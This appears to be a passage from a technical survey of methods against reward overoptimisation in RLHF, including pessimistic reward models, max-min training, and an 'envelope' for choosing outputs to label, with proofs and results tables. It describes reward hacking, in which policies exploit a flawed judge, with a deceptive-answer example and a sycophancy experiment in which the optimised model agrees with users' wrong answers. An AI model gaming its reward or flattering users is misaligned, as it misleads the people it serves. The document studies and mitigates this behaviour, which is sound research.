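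Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the effect of subtracting a baseline. A reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum of features of the response. Their method, AdvPO, lets the adversary change those weights within a limit ρ. Apart from the usual KL penalty, the objective becomes

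E_π[r̂] − E_πb[r̂] − ρ√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

Here g is the policy's average features minus the baseline's, and M summarises the features in the reward model's training data. The penalty is large when the policy differs from the baseline in ways that the training data rarely covered. Without the baseline, g is the policy's average features, so even a policy identical to the baseline incurs a penalty.

The baseline was a set of reference responses, and GPT-4 and human labellers compared the trained models' outputs. On summarisation, the model trained with the baseline won 74% of comparisons against the one trained without it and lost 17%. On conversations with an assistant, it won 36.5% and lost 30.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the uneven quality of the reference responses in the conversation dataset.

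### Max-min training over correlated proxies

Liu, Sun and Zheng train a policy to maximise its worst-case value over the rewards that have correlation c with the proxy. All of these rewards give the reference model the same average. Improvement over the reference model is value minus that average, so the policy with the highest worst-case value also has the highest worst-case improvement.

The adversary controls only the part of the reward that is uncorrelated with the standardised proxy score z. If v is the reward's standard deviation under the reference model, the worst-case improvement has an exact formula, written here with the coverage coefficient C(π):

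v [ c·E_π[z] − √(1 − c²) · √(C(π) − 1 − E_π[z]²) ]

The second square root measures how badly a straight line predicts each response's ratio π/π₀ from its proxy score. It arises because the adversary lowers the reward of responses that the policy favours more than the line predicts, and raises the reward of those it favours less. If the ratio rises exactly linearly with the proxy score, the square root is zero and every reward in the set gives the same improvement.

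In the deceptive-answer example, where the correlation is 0.82, the best policy is of this kind. It never gives the dull answer and gives the deceptive one about 1% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.94, compared with 0.49 for the reference model, and the guarantee is exact. The best policy is the same for any positive c up to about 0.97. At c = 1, the estimate a small sample would probably give, the penalty disappears and the policy always gives the deceptive answer.

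The method of Laidlaw and colleagues, *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation*, has a similar objective. After rescaling the proxy, it maximises

E_π[z] − √(1 − c²) · √(C(π) − 1)

Dividing the max-min objective by vc gives a penalty weight of √(1 − c²)/c, which is larger than Laidlaw's. But this penalty excludes the part of the policy's change that the proxy score explains, whereas Laidlaw's applies to the whole change.

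The experiments use the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied. Most involve many successive actions, so the ratio π/π₀ compares how often the two policies reach a situation and take a given action there. A second network, the discriminator, estimates this ratio by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original implementation of Laidlaw's method trained the discriminator too little, so they also tested a version that trained it fully.

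The table gives rewards in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The worst case excludes actions that the reference policy never took.

| Environment | True reward, Laidlaw | True reward, Laidlaw with full discriminator | True reward, max-min | Worst case, Laidlaw | Worst case, Laidlaw with full discriminator | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
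| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Grid world | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | not tested | 5.4 | −1.8 | not tested | −0.1 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than Laidlaw's original method in all five environments, but a lower true reward in the traffic, grid-world and language-model environments. The true-reward comparison is biased towards Laidlaw's method because its settings were chosen for the highest true reward, which a developer could not normally do.

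Despite the reassuring ranking, every max-min policy has a negative worst-case score, whereas the reference policy scores exactly zero under every reward in the set. Leaving the reference policy unchanged would therefore have been better in all five environments, by the measure that the method optimises. The formula guarantees an improvement only if training comes close to the best policy, and here it did not.

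The results also depend heavily on c. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies at nine values of c in each of four environments. The max-min policy earned less true reward than the reference policy in 23 of the 36 cases. Laidlaw's method did so in 21, but the matching penalty weights covered only a narrow range. For the main results, they chose the c with the best worst-case reward, but each c defines a different set, and a larger c usually makes the worst case milder for the same policy. They suggest starting with a moderate c, or estimating it from labelled samples and using the lower end of the confidence interval. They also propose minimising the largest regret across values of c, but leave this to future work.

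A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. This rules out many bizarre rewards and shows which feature the policy neglects. For the max-min policy in traffic, the worst-case reward puts almost all its weight on the distance between cars. Policies trained with this version had a guaranteed improvement of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in pandemic policy. When the worst case used the true reward's features instead of the proxy's, these figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

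### Training a pessimistic reward model

Another approach puts the caution into the reward model, so that the policy can then optimise it freely. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their method PET. It starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

w · ( E_π(r)[r] − E_πb[r] ) + loss(r)

The loss measures how badly r predicts the recorded comparisons. The policy π(r) is best-of-N with r as the score. Fine-tuning therefore lowers the reward, relative to the baseline, of whatever best-of-N currently selects, unless the comparisons support that reward. The loss penalises implausible rewards instead of forbidding them, so there is no fixed uncertainty set.

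Best-of-N makes the adversarial training manageable. Selecting responses by r achieves at least as high a reward under r as selecting them by any other score, so the policy needs no training. In each iteration, the system samples responses, picks the one the current reward model scores highest, and updates only the reward model.

The main tests used models with 1 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of texts to summarise. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each summary with one written by a person. These are the win rates for best-of-N with each reward model:

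| Number of draws | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic reward model | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |

The caption labels these figures as results on IMDB film reviews, but the introduction reports two of them as summarisation results. PET's lead shrinks from 9.8 percentage points at 16 draws to 2.6 at 128. The ordinary model's win rate never falls as the number of draws grows, so this test does not show PET preventing overoptimisation.

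The stronger evidence comes from reinforcement learning with PPO:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114 |
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 193 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result. Xu and colleagues conclude that KL penalties are too restrictive because they exclude good policies far from the reference model. A policy at a divergence of 114 did perform well, which supports this conclusion. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty came within 0.6 percentage points of that policy, so on this task PET mostly replaced the KL penalty with another safeguard, the pessimistic reward model.

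The gain was larger on IMDB, where the task was to continue a film review in a positive tone. The same classifier labelled the comparisons and scored the results, so its score was the true reward. PET with PPO scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best of the other methods.

### When the adversary becomes a supervised loss

The adversary can also disappear into the training loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from

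max_π min_r { w · ( E_π[r] − E_πb[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) ) + loss(r) }

They prove that the order of the maximum and minimum can be reversed under certain conditions. For a given r, the best policy is then the exponential tilt π_r, whose KL-regularised objective is worth (1/β) log Z. Rearranging the tilt formula gives the reward in terms of this policy:

r(y) = (1/β) [ log(π_r(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z ]

Subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels log Z and leaves, apart from a constant, −(1/β) E_πb[log π_r(y)]. This is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. A reward that favours the baseline corresponds to a policy that often gives the baseline's responses, so when the adversary pushes the reward towards favouring the baseline, it also pushes the policy towards imitating it.

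The other term becomes the loss of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The full loss is therefore the DPO loss plus a weighted supervised loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues call this method regularised preference optimisation and use annotators' preferred responses as the baseline.

The paper's three-response example shows the problem that the supervised term addresses. The data contain only one comparison, in which a is preferred to b, and the third response, c, is the worst. DPO's loss allows a policy that never gives b but gives c half the time. The supervised term rewards giving a, so the policy moves to giving only a.

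The theory guarantees regret that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, but the constants are large. If rewards range from 0 to 3, it takes roughly 300,000 comparisons for the bound to fall to 1, even when the data cover the best policy well and the reward models are simple. The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidate reward models is exactly right. The proof that justifies the reversal requires a convexity-like condition that neural networks need not meet.

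In tests on two models with about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the regularised version to DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons. Each test used only 150 prompts, so gaps of this size could be due to chance. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate adjusted for response length rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. But when Xu and colleagues later ran the published code in their own comparison, the regularised version scored 34.0% on summarisation, compared with 38.8% for DPO, and also did slightly worse on IMDB.

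Robust DPO, from Ahmed and colleagues, adjusts a model that DPO has already trained. Their set allows each reward to be wrong by up to κ(y), so the worst case for any policy lowers every reward by its full κ(y). The robust policy is

π_robust(y) ∝ π_DPO(y) · exp(−β κ(y))

In the earlier comparison-graph example, κ was 0.17R for B and 0.34R for the rarely compared C. With R = 1 and β = 4, the adjustment halves the odds of C relative to B. If κ were the same for every response, the adjustment would have no effect.

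These intervals let the adversary choose the worst reward for each response separately. Zhang and colleagues prove that their AdvPO objective is less cautious than penalising responses one at a time, because it uses a single set of weights to determine every reward.

In a grid world with twice the usual randomness, robust DPO earned 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke 73% fewer constraints. The language-model test was less informative. The adjusted model ranked 58% of pairs correctly, the same as before the adjustment, and its confidence interval includes the 50% expected from guessing.

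### Improving on the previous round

The baseline can also move during training. Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, trains in rounds and uses the previous round's policy as the baseline. In each round, the system:

1. trains an exploratory policy whose responses differ from the baseline's in ways that earlier comparisons covered poorly;
2. collects preferences between the two policies' responses;
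3. forms the set of reward models that explain all the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one;
4. finds the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the baseline.

In practice, the last two steps become alternating updates. The reward model learns to predict the comparisons while lowering the policy's reward relative to the baseline's, and the policy learns to increase that reward.

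If every round's set contains the true reward, no round makes the policy worse. Total regret over K rounds grows roughly as √K, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But if a set omits the true reward, the policy can get worse, and that worse policy becomes the next round's baseline.

Jia ran 300 rounds, with GPT-4 labelling 32 comparisons in each. Average accuracy on five reasoning, knowledge and maths benchmarks reached 57.6% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 50.8% for the best competing method. For Qwen2-7B, the figures were 72.4% and 67.6%. Replacing the adversarial step with ordinary reward modelling lowered performance considerably, so exploration alone does not explain the gain. Average accuracy does not test the guaranteed improvement that the method optimises.

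### Reward-model ensembles

An older cautious method uses an ensemble of reward models and penalises disagreement among them. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The penalty does not catch errors that all the models share, like those of the judges in Zhou's self-play experiments.

Ensembles also require keeping several reward models in memory, which often means using smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues found that on summarisation, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily as the proxy's error grew, and using five models did not help. In the language-model test by Liu, Sun and Zheng, an ensemble raised the unscaled true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, while max-min training reached 16.32 and Laidlaw's method reached 16.51.

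### What a guaranteed floor costs

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, worst-case-value training gained only 0.79, compared with 1.27 for plain GRPO. Critics of worst-case training argue that it gives up too much reward to protect against unlikely errors. The results for PET and for Jia's method show that this loss is avoidable. Both subtract a baseline and use the comparisons to limit which errors the adversary can assume.

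The figures from Liu, Sun and Zheng allow a rough estimate of when max-min training is worthwhile. Suppose a developer believes that each policy will get its own worst-case reward with probability p, and otherwise the true reward measured in the experiment. For the language model, max-min training lowered the true reward by 2.9 points and raised the worst case by 1.7, so it has the higher expected reward only if p is above 63%.

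For traffic, max-min training gave up 4.2 points to raise the worst case by more than 19,000, which is worthwhile even if p is only 0.02%. But that worst case is taken over a set that includes rewards nobody would recognise as a goal for traffic control. With rewards limited to weighted sums of the proxy's features, the second version of max-min training gave up 0.45 points to raise the worst case by 0.89, which is worthwhile only if p is at least 34%. Whether to raise the worst case therefore depends mostly on which rewards the developer considers plausible.

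These thresholds assume that gains and losses of equal size matter equally. The floor matters more to a hospital whose current model is already acceptable than to a developer testing prototypes, who can discard a bad model with little loss.

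## Choosing which outputs to label before training

The methods so far take the judge's scores as given and hedge against errors in them. A developer who can obtain a few true-reward labels can instead use them to correct the judge, then train against the corrected judge in the usual way. In this approach, the uncertainty set helps the developer decide which outputs to label.

### Label, recalibrate, train

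Dandapanthula and colleagues study a procedure with three steps:

1. Draw n outputs from a query distribution ρ and obtain their true rewards.
2. Use these labels to recalibrate the judge, which gives a corrected score r_c.
3. Train the reference model π₀ against r_c at pressure β.

The theory allows any method of recalibration. A developer might rewrite the judge's rubric so that the judge agrees with experts, or replace the judge's score with the true reward on each labelled output.

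Developers often label outputs from the current model. In the two-answer example, 20 such outputs would probably include no bad answer, so the judge would appear to need no correction.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces overoptimisation to this kind of gap. It finds that errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most, and the starting model rarely writes such responses. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained directly on the stronger models' responses is unreliable for the policy the developer wants to improve. The paper instead uses those responses to write rubrics.

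The usual remedy is iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which developers collect new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds on a small policy, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, especially when each new reward model was trained on comparisons from all earlier rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

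Each round also requires more annotation and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues collect all their labels in one batch, but they use the judge-optimised model to choose which outputs to label, so the developer still trains twice, once against the original judge and once against the corrected one.

### Coverage times variance

The quality of the final model depends on the errors that remain after recalibration. Let d(y) = r*(y) − r_c(y) be the remaining error on output y, and define a series of rewards that runs from the corrected score to the true reward:

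r_t(y) = r_c(y) + t · d(y), for t from 0 to 1

Let π_t be the exponential tilt of the reference model by r_t. Then π_0 is the policy that the developer will obtain, written π_c below to avoid confusion with the reference model, and π_1 is the policy π_r* that the true reward would have produced. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the KL-regularised regret satisfies

J(π_r*) − J(π_c) ≤ (β/2) · [max over t and y of π_t(y)/ρ(y)] · Var_ρ(d)

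The term in brackets is the *coverage factor*. It is large if some policy in the series often gives an output that the query distribution ρ rarely draws. The last term is the variance of the remaining error on outputs drawn from ρ, which is zero if the error is the same for every output.

The proof starts from the result in the first section that this regret equals KL(π_c‖π_r*)/β. Define

A(t) = log Σ π₀(y) exp(β r_t(y))

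which is the logarithm of the constant that normalises π_t. The log of the ratio π_c(y)/π_r*(y) is A(1) − A(0) − β d(y). Averaging it over outputs from π_c gives

KL(π_c‖π_r*) = A(1) − A(0) − β E_πc[d]

The slope of A at t = 0 is β E_πc[d], so the KL divergence is the height of the curve A above its own tangent line by the time t reaches 1. That height depends on the curvature, which is β² Var_πt(d) at each t. Taylor's theorem therefore gives an exact formula for the regret:

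J(π_r*) − J(π_c) = β ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_πt(d) dt

The developer measures the error on outputs from ρ, but this formula needs its variance under every π_t. Variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number, so measuring distances from the average error under ρ can only increase it:

Var_πt(d) ≤ E_πt[(d − E_ρ[d])²] = Σ ρ(y) · [π_t(y)/ρ(y)] · (d(y) − E_ρ[d])²

Replacing each ratio with the coverage factor leaves the coverage factor times Var_ρ(d). The integral of 1 − t is one half, which completes the proof.

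The regret bound depends on the square of the error, whereas the earlier bounds for plain regret are proportional to the error. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) had already proved a similar bound in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, with regret at most β times the error variance under a policy between π_c and π_r*. They use it to show that, when the target regret is small, dividing it by 10 takes about 10 times as many labels, instead of the 100 times required by earlier analyses.

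Their procedure labels responses from the reference model, trains a policy on the resulting reward estimate, and then labels responses from that policy. The first batch must be large enough to estimate every reward to within about 1/β. If the estimate could be wrong on only one response, the batch size grows as β² divided by that response's probability. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is about 530 labels for the bad answer in the two-answer example and 16 million for a one-in-a-million response. The procedure is therefore practical only when labels on common responses also help estimate the rewards of rare ones.

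### The envelope

The coverage factor depends on the true reward, which the developer does not know. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore use an uncertainty set U that contains both the true reward and the corrected score. If U is convex, it also contains every r_t between them. The worst possible coverage factor is then

C_U(ρ) = max over r in U and all y of π_r(y)/ρ(y)

where π_r is the exponential tilt of the reference model by r.

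For each output, let e(y) be the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. The *envelope* is the query distribution proportional to e(y):

ρ*(y) = e(y)/Z_U, with Z_U = Σ e(y)

A short argument from Yuri Shtarkov's work on data compression shows that the envelope has the smallest worst-case coverage factor. For any ρ, this factor is the largest value of e(y)/ρ(y). The largest value is at least the average, and the average under ρ is

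Σ ρ(y) · e(y)/ρ(y) = Σ e(y) = Z_U

Therefore, no query distribution can have a worst-case coverage factor below Z_U. The envelope achieves this value because its ratio e(y)/ρ*(y) is Z_U for every output. Any other distribution gives at least one output less probability than the envelope, so the ratio for that output exceeds Z_U.

Shtarkov's original problem was to choose a code before seeing the message. The regret is how much longer the encoded message is than it would have been under the best code in a given family, chosen in hindsight. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) explains that the same normalised maximum gives every message equal regret, which is the logarithm of the normalising constant. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching identity for agents that take a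 series of actions. The best achievable coverage equals the sum, over all situation-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy reaches each pair.

Calculating e(y) requires choosing a specific set U. Dandapanthula and colleagues use the squared-error set described earlier, in which the judge's error has a variance of at most M² under the judge-optimised model and a range of at most S.

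Consider an output y that the judge-optimised model gives with probability p. Within this set, the change that makes y most common after training raises its score by the same amount g relative to every other output. Uneven gaps would use up more of the variance limit and leave some rival outputs with more weight. An equal gap of g has variance g²p(1 − p), so the largest permitted gap is

σ(p) = min{ M/√(p(1 − p)), S }

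Raising a score by σ multiplies the output's odds by exp(βσ). Converting the odds back to a probability gives

e(y) = p / (p + (1 − p) exp(−βσ(p)))

The envelope therefore depends on the judge and the reference model only through the judge-optimised model's probabilities. It multiplies each probability by a weight that is largest for rare outputs and never exceeds exp(βS), then normalises the results. A developer can sample from it by rejecting some of the judge-optimised model's outputs or by fine-tuning with a bonus. A sup-norm ball of radius δ gives the same formula with σ = 2δ for every output.

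Without the cap S, the permitted gap would grow without limit as p approached zero, and e(y) would approach 1 for every rare output. The envelope would then be almost uniform over a huge number of texts, most of them useless.

### The two-answer example

Let M = 1, S = 2 and β = 4. The judge-optimised model gives the bad answer with probability 0.63. The variance limit would allow a gap of 2.07, so the cap of 2 applies to both answers. The cap multiplies the odds of each answer by exp(8), about 2,981, which gives e = 0.9998 for the bad answer and 0.9994 for the good one. Sampling from the envelope therefore produces each answer about half the time. The true reward just fits in the set, because the judge's error has a range of exactly 2 and a standard deviation of 0.97.

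The next table applies the bound to the judge before any correction, using the worst coverage factor over U.

| Source of labels | Bad answers among them | Worst coverage factor | Variance of the judge's error | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 3% | 33.3 | 0.12 | 7.8 |
| Judge-optimised model | 63% | 2.7 | 0.93 | 5.0 |
| Envelope | 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |

The error variance is lowest on the reference model's outputs, but only because they rarely include the answer that the judge gets wrong. The coverage factor more than offsets this lower variance.

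The actual regret of training against the uncorrected judge is 1.01, about a quarter of the envelope's bound. The bound uses an error variance of 2.0 throughout, but in the exact formula the variance never exceeds 1 and drops to 0.12 halfway between the judge's score and the true reward.

Now suppose the labels lead the developer to score both answers equally, which removes only half of the error. The variance under the envelope falls to 0.25 and the bound falls to 1.0. The actual regret is 0.02, the same as the reference model's, because equal scores leave the model unchanged. If the developer labels 20 answers drawn from the envelope, the chance of never seeing the bad answer is about one in a million.

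Labelling the judge-optimised model's outputs would also work well here, because the judge overrates the answer this model gives most often. It works badly when the judge underrates ordinary answers. Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer, with true reward 3, 97% of the time and an ornate answer, with true reward 2, 3% of the time. The judge scores the ornate answer correctly but gives the plain one 0. At β = 4, the judge-optimised model gives the ornate answer 98.9% of the time, so a sample of 20 outputs has an 81% chance of containing no plain answer. The envelope with M = 1 and S = 3 again draws each answer about half the time.

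*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) has a different aim in choosing pairs of responses for annotators to compare. It draws some pairs entirely from the current policy. For the other pairs, it takes one response from a version of the policy moved further from the reference model and one from a version moved back towards it. Feng and colleagues show that fitting these comparisons changes the policy in approximately the direction that raises the true KL-regularised objective.

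This makes each round of labelling more informative, but it does not protect against the worst plausible error. When training starts, the current policy and both modified versions are identical to the reference model. In the two-answer example, only 3% of the responses would be bad at that point.

### How many labels it takes

Dandapanthula and colleagues also count the labels needed in a larger version of the two-answer example. The reference model gives one good output with probability 1 − ε, and K bad outputs share the remaining probability ε equally. The good output has a true reward of 0, which the judge scores correctly, but each bad output has a true reward of −1 and a judge score of γ > 0. Labelling an output corrects the judge's score for that output only, so training can still exploit any unlabelled bad output.

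Their theorem has three parts, which hold when β is large enough for the judge's errors to matter. For any small failure probability α:

- With up to (K/2ε) log(K/(8 log(1/α))) labels from the reference model, at least 4 log(1/α) bad outputs remain unlabelled with probability at least 1 − α.
- With 2(K + 1) log(K/α) labels from the envelope, every bad output has a label with probability at least 1 − α. The trained policy is then the one that the true reward would have produced.
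- With up to (K/2) log(K/(8 log(1/α))) labels, no query distribution does better than the reference model's guarantee of failure in the first part.

Ignoring constant factors, sampling outputs from the reference model requires (K/ε) log K labels, while sampling from the envelope requires K log K, which is the best possible.

The proof treats labelling as a coupon-collector problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until they have every kind. A draw from the reference model produces a particular bad output with probability ε/K, so n draws miss it with probability (1 − ε/K)ⁿ. Under the pressure condition, e(y) is at least 1/2 for every bad output. None of the K + 1 outputs has an e(y) above 1, so a draw from the envelope produces each bad output with probability at least 1/(2(K + 1)). The third part of the theorem follows because the K bad outputs have an average probability of at most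 1/K under any distribution.

The figures below use K = 100, ε = 0.03 and γ = 1, with β = 4, M = 1 and S = 2 as before. The last column assumes the number of unlabelled bad outputs equals its average.

| Source of labels | Average draws to label all 100 bad outputs | Bad outputs still unlabelled after 500 draws | Share of bad outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 17,300 | 86 | 59% |
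| Judge-optimised model | 830 | 4.3 | 7% |
| Envelope | 520 | 0.7 | 1% |

The envelope needs about one thirty-third as many draws as the reference model, a ratio close to ε. Its advantage over the judge-optimised model is much smaller, and the theorem does not prove that this advantage exists in general. The proof shows that the judge-optimised model gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/(2K), so it also needs only about K log K labels. The order-of-magnitude saving comes from labelling the outputs that training against the judge would produce, and the envelope's weights improve the constant factor in this example.

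Those weights can also increase the number of draws needed to label every bad output. The theorem represents all good answers by a single output, but a good answer usually has many wordings. Suppose there are 900 equally common wordings. The judge-optimised model produces each of them less often than any one bad output, so the envelope raises their share. Only 16% of the envelope's draws are then bad, and labelling all 100 bad outputs takes about 3,200 draws on average, nearly four times as many as with the judge-optimised model. The envelope uses labels on harmless rare outputs because they cannot be distinguished from harmful ones in advance.

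Assuming that each label corrects only one output is pessimistic in the other direction. If the bad outputs all share one fault and a single example is enough for the developer to fix the rubric, finding a bad output takes an average of 33 draws from the reference model. It takes one or two draws from the envelope when there is a single good output, and about six with the 900 wordings.

### Conditions on the guarantee

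The envelope minimises an upper bound on regret rather than regret itself. The choice of ρ affects both the coverage factor and the error variance, but the envelope minimises only the coverage factor. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore replace the variance with its largest possible value, which gives a bound that the envelope does minimise. The error between two rewards in U has a range of at most 2S, so its variance is at most S² and the regret is at most (β/2) · S² · C_U(ρ). In the two-answer example, this bound is 16, while the actual regret before any correction is 1.01.

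The true reward and the corrected score must also both be in U, but developers typically cannot verify this for the true reward. Underestimating S can bring back the original problem. In the example with plain and ornate answers, the judge's error has a range of 3, and with S = 0.5 the envelope draws the plain answer only 7% of the time.

Long responses create another problem because each one is extremely improbable. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. With β = 4 and S = 2, all such responses receive almost the same weight, e⁸, so the envelope is almost identical to the judge-optimised model. The coverage factor is then about 3,000, and the regret bound is about 6,000 times the error variance.

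For the weights to favour the rarer responses, S would have to be around 11, but most judges scoring from 0 to 1 could not be wrong by nearly that much. The coverage factor would also be extremely large at that value of S. So for free-form text, the theory is more useful as a reason to label outputs that training would make common than as a numerical guarantee.

The variance in the bound is the true variance over all outputs from ρ, which the developer has to estimate. An estimate from the labels used to correct the judge is too low. If the developer replaces the judge's score with the label on every labelled output, the error on those outputs is zero even when the judge's other mistakes remain. The developer therefore needs a separate set of labels to estimate the variance.

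The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact exponential tilt of the corrected score, so the bound does not cover any regret that results when training falls short of it. The envelope's formula makes the same assumption about the judge-optimised model. If that model has not yet learned to exploit one of the judge's errors, its probabilities understate how common the affected outputs could become, and the envelope may miss those outputs.

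## Sampling the envelope and what the experiments found

A developer cannot calculate the envelope directly by listing every possible response, so the outputs to label have to come from a model. Dandapanthula and colleagues give two ways to sample them, both starting from the judge-optimised model.

### Two ways to draw from the envelope

The envelope multiplies the judge-optimised model's probability p for each output by the weight

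w(p) = 1 / (p + (1 − p) exp(−βσ(p)))

and normalises the results, where σ(p) is the largest permitted gap from the previous section.

The first method is rejection sampling. The developer draws an output from the judge-optimised model and accepts it with probability

exp(−βS) · w(p)

The chance of drawing and then accepting an output is proportional to p · w(p), so the accepted outputs follow the envelope exactly. On average, the developer needs exp(βS)/Z_U draws for each accepted output, where Z_U is the envelope's normalising constant. In the two-answer example with M = 1, S = 2 and β = 4, that is about 1,500 draws. Changing S while keeping β = 4 shows how fast the cost grows:

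| β × S | Average draws per accepted answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 8 | 1,490 |
| 12 | 81,000 |

Most of these draws are avoidable in such a small example. The larger of the two weights is only 2.7, so accepting each answer with probability w(p)/2.7 gives the same distribution after about 1.3 draws on average. This requires knowing the probability of the rarest output. A language model can give responses so improbable that their weights reach the maximum of exp(βS).

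Long responses can take little compute to sample for a different reason. When p is very small, the acceptance probability is close to 1/(1 + p · exp(βS)), so the sampler keeps nearly every response whose probability is far below exp(−βS). These include the previous section's 200-token responses, for which the envelope barely differs from the judge-optimised model.

The same trade-off applies at any acceptance rate α. A share α of the judge-optimised model's outputs is accepted and follows the envelope, and the remaining 1 − α is rejected. The *total variation distance* between the model and the envelope, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs, is therefore at most 1 − α. If rejection sampling accepts most draws, the envelope cannot differ much from the judge-optimised model.

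The second method is to fine-tune a model to produce the envelope. The developer trains the reference model at pressure β against the judge's score plus the bonus

b(y) = (1/β) log w(p)

which lies between 0 and S. The exponential tilt turns this bonus into a factor of exp(βb) = w(p), so the exact solution is the envelope. In the two-answer example, the bonus is 0.12 for the bad answer and 0.25 for the good one, which is just enough to make them equally common.

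The bonus depends on the judge-optimised model's probabilities, which stay fixed while the sampler trains. The developer therefore has to train the sampler as a third model, in addition to the judge-optimised model and the final one.

### Tests on short lists of outputs

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the fine-tuning method on 486 artificial problems with 32 to 512 outputs, few enough that they could calculate the exact envelope for comparison. They ran three optimisation methods on each problem with three random seeds. They counted a run as successful if its sampler was within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the envelope after 2,048 updates.

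| Optimisation method | Successes at β = 0.5 | At β = 2 | At β = 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 486 | 486 | 486 | 1,458 of 1,458 |
| Adam, exact gradients | 486 | 486 | 270 | 1,242 of 1,458 |
| Adam, sampled gradients | 486 | 459 | 81 | 1,026 of 1,458 |

Adam is a standard optimiser for neural networks. The natural gradient method instead measures each step by how much it changes the output probabilities. The last row most resembles language-model training, which estimates gradients from samples. That version failed most often at high pressure, where rejection sampling also needs many draws. On the same problems, with a limit of 200,000 draws each, rejection sampling collected all 512 requested outputs in 252 cases and none in 167. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated a scalable version of the fine-tuning method for language models.

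A separate simulation compared sources of labels. Four bad outputs shared 1% of the reference model's probability, alongside 1, 5 or 13 good ones. The bad outputs had a true reward of −1, but the judge scored them all at 6 in one version and at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 in another. Each label corrected the score of one output.

At β = 2, training against the uncorrected judge gave a KL-regularised regret of about 3.3 in the first version and 4.0 in the second. Up to 64 labels on samples from the reference model barely changed either figure, while 64 labels on samples from the envelope reduced them by at least 3.0 and 3.7 respectively. Fewer labels were enough when there were fewer good outputs. With 13 good outputs and equal judge scores, the first 16 envelope labels brought no improvement. The simulation used the true reward to set M and S, which somewhat favours the envelope in these results.

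### Agreement with a mistaken user

The next experiment used a real language model and judge, but still calculated the result of training exactly. It was about *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and its prompt included facts supporting the correct one, so it was wrong 3.1% of the time.

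The same model served as the judge and was told to give +1 for supporting the user's belief, 0 for a neutral answer or polite correction, and −1 for hostility. The true reward was 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The main test had 58 questions whose answers the researchers had confirmed, which gave 116 possible answers to label. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with that answer's true reward. The researchers then calculated the exponential tilt at β = 4 and averaged the error over 512 random draws of the labels.

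| Labels used to correct the judge | Wrong answers after optimisation |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7% |
| 256 from the reference model | 33.5% |
| 256 from the envelope | 2.1% |
| All 116 answers | 0.06% |

Collecting all 116 labels took 450 draws on average from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference model. The second figure is a minimum, because 73 of the 512 runs had not finished after 20,000 draws.

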